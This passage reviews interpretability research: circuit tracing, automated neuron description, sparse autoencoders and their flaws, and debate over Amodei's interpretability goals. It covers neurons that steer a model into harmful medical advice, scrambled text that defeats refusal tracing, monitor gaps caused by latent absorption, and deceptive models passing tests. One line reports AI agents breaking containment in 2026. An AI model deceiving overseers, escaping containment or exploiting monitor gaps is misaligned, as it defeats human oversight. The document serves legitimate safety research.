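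The researchers then repeated Anthropic's Dallas study. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, even though the model and the parts were different. Changing the neurons in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

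The Dallas circuit is one of the better-supported findings in the field because results from two methods and two models agree. The published diagrams leave out a lot, since the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those the method selected. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Automated tracing

In most circuit work from 2026, researchers try to have AI do this interpretation. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces the neurons, groups those with similar causes and effects, and has language models describe each group. The system recovered the Dallas circuit without human labeling.

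The researchers also tried the system on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give harmful medical advice. In the prompt, a rushed user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills. The system found a group of 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" and seemed to steer the model towards safe answers. Disabling these neurons raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies became incoherent. Doubling the activity of a group that responded to "ridiculous" raised the share to 90%.

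This partly explains why the prompt works but doesn't yet provide a fix. Disabling a third group of neurons eliminated the harmful replies, but those neurons seem to help the model follow instructions in general.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler approach, asking a language model to group the features in each graph based on their descriptions. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the model found the intermediate state or country 97 times, at about 5 cents per graph. It did much worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers had already found by hand.

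Patel and colleagues also looked for new mechanisms in 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. A language model rated the graphs and selected ten, and the researchers found two of those interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model under study completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. That suggests the model was planning to name a river, but the researchers did not report an intervention to test this.

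Other AI agents handle different parts of the work. The agent in *MechRL* searches for a circuit but doesn't interpret it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the researcher supplies the circuit, and agents examine each part and describe what it does. Such descriptions are hard to evaluate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks test whether a method locates the right parts, and hardly any test the explanation. Tests on famous circuits can also overstate an agent's ability, because its language model may have read about them in training.

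The largest of these efforts concerns single neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and write short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active, which is also when it has most of its influence.

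### How much of a large model circuits explain

Tested circuit explanations probably cover a very small share of a large model's behavior, although none of these studies measures that share. Anthropic's figure of a quarter would be far too high an estimate, because it applies only to prompts that the researchers chose to try. They also say that even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

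Counts of neurons or circuits don't show how well researchers understand a model either. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neurons in another open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function. Knowing those functions is useful, but it doesn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce a particular answer. An automated system had discovered thousands of circuits by 2025, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), but a circuit still has to be explained after it is found.

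Labor used to be the most obvious limit. Labeling one attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours, so 1,000 graphs would take one person roughly six months to a year. Automated labeling, at 5 cents a graph, would cost about $50. People still have to check the labels and design experiments to test them, which now takes longer than the labeling.

Explanations are also hard to extend beyond the prompts that produced them. The indirect-object circuit came from sentences built on 15 templates. Attribution graphs can handle any text, but each one explains a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a circuit from one prompt may not explain another even when both lead to the same word.

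Error nodes also limit the method, because nobody can interpret them. In one example graph, the researchers could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. The gaps can be much worse on unusual text. When Claude refused a request for malware that was typed in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell from the graph what had triggered the refusal. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use text like this, so the method is weakest on some of the inputs that matter most for safety.

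## What sparse autoencoders do and what they found

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers built SAEs to undo superposition, in which a model packs, for example, thousands of features into a few hundred neurons. A dictionary with thousands of entries might give each feature its own entry. Within a year, researchers had scaled the method from a toy model to GPT-4 and found many recognizable concepts. Some of the method's faults come from the training objective, so larger dictionaries don't fix them.

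Researchers now usually call a dictionary entry a latent. Early papers called it a feature, but that word also means a property the model represents, and nobody knows how well dictionary entries match those properties.

### The algorithm

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector **x**, a list of *n* numbers, and calculates a strength for each of *M* latents, where *M* is usually much larger than *n*:

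*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

Here **e**ᵢ is a list of *n* weights belonging to latent *i*. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The number *b*ᵢ shifts that sum up or down, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

**x̂** = **c** + Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

**x̂** is the reconstruction, **d**ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, and **c** is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over billions of activations:

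*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In this simple version every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Unlike a linear probe, which needs labeled examples of the concept it should detect, an SAE is trained only on activations. Its latents become meaningful, when they do, because a few meaningful directions happen to describe an activation compactly.

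### A worked example

Suppose the activation is **x** = (3, 5), and the dictionary has three latents with directions **d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (0, 1) and **d**₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights are **e**₁ = (1, −¾), **e**₂ = (−4/3, 1) and **e**₃ = (5/3, 0), and the other constants are zero. The encoder's three totals are −0.75, 1 and 5, which ReLU turns into strengths of 0, 1 and 5. The decoder then computes 1 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 5), which equals **x**.

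The table compares this description with two others of the same activation.

| Strengths of latents 1, 2 and 3 | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 0 | (3, 5) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 0, 1, 5 | (3, 5) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 0, 0, 5.8 | (3.48, 4.64) | 0.36 | 5.8 | 6.16 | 23.56 |

With λ = 1, the exact description using latents 2 and 3 has the lowest loss of the three. With λ = 4, using latent 3 alone gives a lower loss, even though the reconstruction is slightly wrong. Greater sparsity reduces accuracy, so whoever trains the autoencoder has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

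The penalty also makes an SAE's latent strengths systematically too low, a side effect called shrinkage. With λ = 4, the loss falls further, to 19.56, if the strength of latent 3 drops from 5.8 to 3.8. The squared error rises from 0.36 to 4.36, but the penalty falls by 8.

The encoder above also has limits. Given the activation (1, 0), it correctly gives latent 1 a strength of 1, but it gives latent 3 a strength of 5/3 instead of zero. Training might find better weights, but a single weighted sum per latent can't always separate overlapping directions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team called this type of encoder "a weak function with a range of issues" in an early progress update.

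Two later designs reduce shrinkage by separating the choice of latents from the measurement of their strengths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the *K* strongest latents and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero if its strength is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

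### A one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), published by Anthropic in October 2023, did more than any other study to popularize SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the researchers focused on one with 4,096.

One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron behaved like this, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the SAE had found something the model used rather than just a pattern in the data.

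The researchers chose examples like this because they were easy to test. To assess typical latents, one of them scored a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median score for latents was 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

The most striking discovery involved base64, a code that represents computer data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, while the dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they noticed that it responded to strings that would decode into readable text. Nobody would have built a probe for this distinction, because nobody suspected that such a small model made it. Olah had hoped interpretability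 would help with safety by finding unexpected things, though this one was harmless.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on anything larger than a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

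Many of the latents were surprisingly abstract. One responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Another responded to both insecure code and images of people bypassing security measures.

The latents also affected what Claude did. When the researchers raised the insecure-code latent to five times its highest normal value, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security hole. When they raised a latent for flattery in the same way, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses."

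One experiment came closer to a safety application. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and Claude said it had. Just before that reply, a latent for internal conflict was active. Raising it to twice its normal maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain it couldn't forget. A latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The researchers said they might not have thought to look for internal conflict in advance.

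Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies, so a latent for deception is not evidence that the model is deceptive. They also said that many of the latents could plausibly be useful for safety, but that their work had not shown that any were.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often the training text mentioned it. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The reconstruction can still include a concept that lacks its own latent, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New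 York City. But a concept represented this way is much harder to find or monitor.

The larger SAEs had a higher share of dead latents, which Templeton and colleagues defined as latents that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million active latents out of 34 million.

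### GPT-4

The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They largely solved the problem of dead latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of this SAE's latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these two changes.

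They also found that, at a fixed number of active latents, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately, along a fairly predictable curve. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, and their reconstructions improved more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### Gemma Scope and the cost of coverage

The SAEs for Claude and GPT-4 each covered a single point in a model that outsiders couldn't inspect. In August 2024, Google DeepMind publicly released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that covers every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B version. Each layer of the smaller models has separate SAEs for the attention output, the neuron output and the running total that layers pass on to one another (the residual stream).

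The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of these probably overlap. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computing as GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 20,000 one-terabyte laptops. Keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them.

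Training one SAE does not take much compute. Eight of Google's older AI chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 latents. At that speed, training on the 8 billion tokens used for a typical SAE takes about a day. The compute adds up when this training is repeated at every point in the model and at several levels of sparsity.

Finding every feature in the largest models is impractical with these methods. Templeton and colleagues thought that doing so across all layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing than training the model had. Since a tool that needs more computing than the training of the model it explains is hard to justify as a routine safety check, they concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

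Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025. It covers the full Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). It combines SAEs with transcoders so that researchers can study both what the model's representations contain and how they lead to its behavior.

Crosscoders, another relative of the SAE, can read and reconstruct several layers at once. Anthropic's attribution graphs also rely on a transcoder, so part of the return on SAEs came from the circuit research they made possible.

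Gemma Scope is probably the clearest contribution of this period to researchers outside the large companies, because few of those researchers could have paid for it themselves. Whether it was worth the cost depends on how good the dictionaries are, and they have problems.

### Lost performance

Researchers can test an SAE directly by running the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations. If the SAE had captured everything important, the model would predict text as well as before. When Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

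The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from deleting the activations. If a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and rises to 12 with the activations deleted, the SAE has "recovered" 98% of the loss. But deleting activations at this point in a model does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, and a rise from 2 to 2.2 could undo a great deal of training. Bricken and colleagues used a similar measure when they reported recovering 79% of the loss with their main dictionary and 94.5% with their largest, and they warned readers to treat those figures with caution.

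Smaller models also lose performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which reconstructions reduced the performance of GPT-2 small by 10% when the SAEs were trained on text from one task, and by 40% when they were trained on general text. In another study it cites, much of the reconstruction error was predictable from the original activation. Random noise would not be, so SAEs seem to be missing some structure that the model has.

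TopK and JumpReLU improved reconstruction accuracy at a given level of sparsity, but they didn't eliminate the error. A dictionary could also score perfectly on both measures without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation, so it would use one latent at a time and make no errors.

### Split and absorbed latents

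Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers disagree about whether this splitting is a fault. A coarse dictionary may still be a useful summary of a fine one, but splitting means that the list of concepts depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

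Absorption is more troublesome because it makes a latent unreliable in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". On "short", both have a strength of 1. An SAE could reconstruct this exactly with two latents, whose strengths add up to 2. It could also tilt the "short" latent so that it points halfway between the two directions. That latent, at a strength of about 1.41, gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty while the "starts with S" latent stays off.

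Training therefore favors the tilted version. The "starts with S" latent still activates on "sun" and "sofa", so its label looks correct, but it does not activate on "short". A latent for deception could have similar gaps, so a monitor that relied on it might miss kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce this problem by training nested dictionaries of several sizes. The smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and so does each larger group that contains it. The smallest group has no room for a latent about "short", so its "starts with S" latent has to cover that word as well.

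In a 2025 report on their own SAE research, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind said this fairly simple change seemed to have made "substantial strides" against absorption. It also helped with composition, in which an SAE merges independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single latent. They remained pessimistic about fixing every fault of this kind.

### Latents that are active too often

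Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, often more than a tenth, and don't seem to mean anything specific. They occur in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Smith and colleagues traced them to the way these designs enforce sparsity.

The usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on how many latents are active on average. Two latents that are each active on 5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that is active on 10% and another that is never active. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage very frequently active latents that help with reconstruction. Smith and colleagues added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares add up to 0.005 (0.05² + 0.05²) for the two latents at 5%, but to 0.01 (0.1²) when one latent is active on 10% and the other never is, so the added term is twice as large in the second case.

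The new penalty removed most of the frequently active latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse, but Smith and colleagues were unsure that it was an improvement. The SAE may have split each meaningless latent into several equally meaningless ones that were active less often. Some of the frequently active latents may also represent something real that nobody has identified yet, in which case removing them would make the dictionary worse.

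The usual quality checks can also miss these latents. In a common check, a language model writes a description of each latent, and researchers test how well the description predicts when the latent is active. They then average the scores over the whole dictionary. If a million latents each detected one pair of words, the dictionary would have an excellent average score even if a few thousand incomprehensible latents did nearly all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent in proportion to how often it is active, which would expose a dictionary like this.

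### Different dictionaries from one model

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that repeating an SAE's training produces a different list of features. If SAEs found the features a model really uses, the lists should be much the same.

Bricken and colleagues had seen more agreement in 2023, when they trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting points and compared the resulting dictionaries. The Arabic latent had a close counterpart in the second dictionary, with a correlation of 0.91. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, against 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the latents were not just artifacts of the method. It is decent evidence for the clearest latents, but two latents with a correlation of 0.72 can still respond quite differently to individual texts. Some of the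 differences may also have come from the two models and not the SAEs.

What an SAE finds also depends on the text it is trained on. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study in which SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. The model already had this behavior, which is one of those that safety researchers most want to study. Smith and colleagues found that further training on a small amount of chat data partly fixed the problem, but this approach only works if researchers already know which kind of text is missing.

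### No list of true features

The faults above are hard to fix because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can see whether an SAE recovers them. Google DeepMind's team tried SAEs on a network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and found it too simple to provide much insight into language models.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, which can mislead. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their numerical scores but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they couldn't identify. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scored highly even though it was much too broad, because the score depended mostly on whether an explanation covered the cases where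 the latent was active and dropped very little if it also covered cases where the latent was inactive. Automated scores may not even show that a latent reflects something the model learned, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that they fail to separate trained models from models with random weights.

Smith and colleagues say they are unsure whether a model contains a definite set of true concepts. If it doesn't, two different dictionaries could both be reasonable descriptions, and the sensible test would be whether either one helps with a practical task.

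That would be a serious setback for the original safety plan. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let researchers rule out certain behaviors entirely. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained and no way to tell when they had found them all. They guessed that 34 million latents, from a single layer, were too few by orders of magnitude.

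## The case for still aiming at full understanding

Supporters of ambitious interpretability think that developers will have to understand a model's internals to catch it deceiving them, and that this ability is worth funding even if it takes another decade to develop. Cammarata gave them a new argument in October 2026, when he argued that the task is much easier than the field had believed because most neurons can be understood individually.

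### An "MRI for AI"

The best-known statement of the ambitious view is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), which compares the field's goal to a medical scanner. Amodei wanted a scan that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where its safeguards are weak. Developers would treat any problem with more training and then scan the model again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after giving a drug.

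He thought ordinary testing couldn't replace the scan, because a deceptive model would behave well in the test. He compared such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

The scan would also have to stay independent of training. If developers trained a model to produce good scans, it might learn to look harmless without being harmless. Amodei therefore advised against training important models directly on interpretability results, and against using the results too often to adjust a single training run. This advice limits how much developers can use the tool. Debugging training runs, a large part of Goodfire's new job at OpenAI, could gradually make the same methods unreliable as an independent check.

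Amodei also thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and that such evidence might just make a slowdown possible. So far the most alarming evidence has come from models' behavior. In the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents built by leading companies broke containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

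Supporters can reply that failures like these show how little behavioral testing reveals. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes this argument about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tested before release but whose problems became apparent only from users' reports. Potts drew nearly the opposite lesson, because people found and fixed the problem without interpretability. The episode shows that the tests were inadequate, but not that interpretability would have done better.

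Amodei said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in startups, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. He also warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires them.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

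In the essay, Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei separately bet that the field would have a sophisticated and reliable scanner within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), so his bet could still prove right if Anthropic missed its goal.

The goal now looks out of reach. As of early December 2026, nobody has a tool that meets it. The deadline, "by 2027", is either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on how one reads it, and Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities this month.

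Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of that number. Researchers also still disagree about what the basic parts of a model are, which makes it harder to build a reliable scanner.

It would be hard to tell whether anyone had met the goal, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can measure what share of problems a tool finds only when they have planted the problems themselves. Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had tried one such exercise, in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, and Amodei says some of them made productive use of interpretability tools.

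### Late payoffs and a deadline

Amodei also wrote that interpretability has "the flavor of basic science". Basic research often produces its benefits late and in ways its funders did not expect, so a funder who stops after five years may miss most of them. Almost half of the field's estimated work through the end of 2025 was done that year, so the field may be at an earlier stage than five years of work would suggest.

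The field's history has examples of this. Signal processing researchers developed the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders for other purposes. Cammarata's main idea in 2026 first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote, and he says people had forgotten it.

But supporters of any unproductive line of research could say the same thing, so the argument needs some sign that this one is getting closer to full understanding. Amodei pointed to the speed of recent progress, writing that a year before his essay researchers could neither trace a model's thoughts nor identify millions of concepts inside it, and that by April 2025 they could do both. This is real progress in scientific knowledge, but not yet in catching dangerous models.

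The argument for patience also conflicts with the argument from safety. Amodei expected that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they arrive in 2027 and the scanner arrives between 2030 and 2035, developers will have to manage without it for three to eight years, which may be the most dangerous years. He suggested that restricting exports of AI chips to China could give the United States a lead of one or two years, and that it could use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable, but even two years is shorter than the minimum gap of three.

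His other answer was that progress isn't "all-or-nothing", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. This claim is more modest than the original hope of ruling out certain behaviors entirely, and it is easier to check, because if partial understanding already helps, it should improve results on practical tasks today.

### Neural networks that are "already clean"

Amodei's essay treats superposition as the obstacle that held the field back until sparse autoencoders arrived. Cammarata thinks researchers, including himself, misdiagnosed the problem.

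The two explanations make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, those things are unrelated and almost any other grouping would have worked as well, so researchers can learn nothing from the grouping. Cammarata argues that the things sharing a neuron are nearly always related, and that researchers often can't see how because they look only at the finished network.

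He calls the process *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones as it learns. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated patterns. Its training history shows how one led to the other.

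Cammarata reexamined the evidence from InceptionV1 that had persuaded the field. In 2020, he and his co-authors had concluded that the cat faces and car fronts that activated one neuron had no feature in common, but the neuron turned out to respond to a V shape in both. They had also studied a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons, and had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit of the kind that superposition would require.

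He then retrained InceptionV1 with several ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. He attributes the original result to design problems that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look less interpretable than they were.

Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than mixing unrelated things together as superposition would predict. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

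This is good evidence about image classifiers, but language models matter more for safety, and Amodei wrote that superposition was a much worse problem in them than in vision. Cammarata's evidence on language models is less complete. Neurons in modern language models can be strongly positive or negative, and he counts each direction, or pole, separately. His audits of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The 2023 test of GPT-2, part of a project he had started at OpenAI, had put the share of interpretable neurons at only 1.7%.

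He warns readers not to take the 90% too literally, since it depends on what counts as one job and on whether to include weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Its supposedly unrelated jobs often turned out to be predicting that the next word was "boat". His tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier words.

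### Tests on language models

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay in November 2026. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the essay. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts.

They identified three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be the wrong unit of analysis. Neurons might rarely do anything identifiable by themselves, their strong activations might be too varied for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. The researchers then tested each possibility:

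1. They found that loss rose by only 2.9% without the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.
2. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the cases that worked the same way. Most neurons had either a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
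3. They tested the descriptions that their AI agents had written. In one test, a model that had read only the description simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Compared with switching the neuron off, this restored 73% of the performance that it was possible to restore. Models also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

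The second test defines a single-function neuron differently. Earlier researchers mostly asked whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common, while Tigges and colleagues asked whether the neuron does the same thing in the network each time. Their question is a sensible one for understanding a computation, but some of the difference from the 2023 results comes from the new definition rather than from the neurons themselves.

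Plausible descriptions are also weak evidence by themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce similarly convincing explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

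The natural alternative to neurons is random directions, which are arbitrary mixes of many neurons. If agents could describe random directions just as well, the result would reflect the agents' skill at writing descriptions and would give no reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines and conclude that neurons are meaningful units in their own right. Their case depends more on how far neurons outperform those baselines than on the descriptions' 95% accuracy, which comes from the fairly easy task of telling text that strongly activates a neuron from random text.

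Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Bible. In both cases it made the model more likely to write "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel, although it looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, the company that did most to popularize sparse autoencoders.

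The claim about sparsity has held up less well. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but they have so many more neurons that the number they need still rises.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
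|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than model size, which is mildly encouraging, but there are still far more than a person could follow. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, as in Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 of the neurons needed for each token would be unexplained.

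The 92.2% figure also leaves out part of the model. Goodfire removed no neurons from the *shared expert*, a subnetwork that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Some of the apparent order in such models may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting of tokens with a standard clustering method. This may not apply to the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

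### What Cammarata's claim would mean for the returns

If Cammarata is right that the networks were not tangled, much of the money spent on sparse autoencoders to untangle them was wasted. Some of the work would still be useful, because researchers developed automated descriptions and ways of tracing circuits alongside the dictionaries, and both also work on neurons. But nobody would have needed to train the dictionaries, which accounted for most of the computing cost of a project like Gemma Scope.

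Full understanding would also be much cheaper than it looked. Neurons are already part of the model, while a complete dictionary of features has to be built, and there are far fewer neurons than features. Based on figures from inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, compared with the billion or more concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain. If an AI agent could study and describe a neuron for $1, describing all of them would cost about $1.3 million, in a field that spends around $100 million a year.

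That would cover only the neurons. Attention layers hold about a third of a standard transformer's parameters, and the neuron results don't explain them.

Some of the improvement came from outside interpretability research. Cammarata says the changes that made later networks more readable were meant to help deep layers learn, and that better interpretability was a side effect. The field benefited here from work that other engineers would have done anyway.

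### Replies from other researchers

Some readers saw the essay as a major moment in the history of science. Others were unimpressed, and the summary of MIT Technology Review's report gives three of their replies. Potts said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture.

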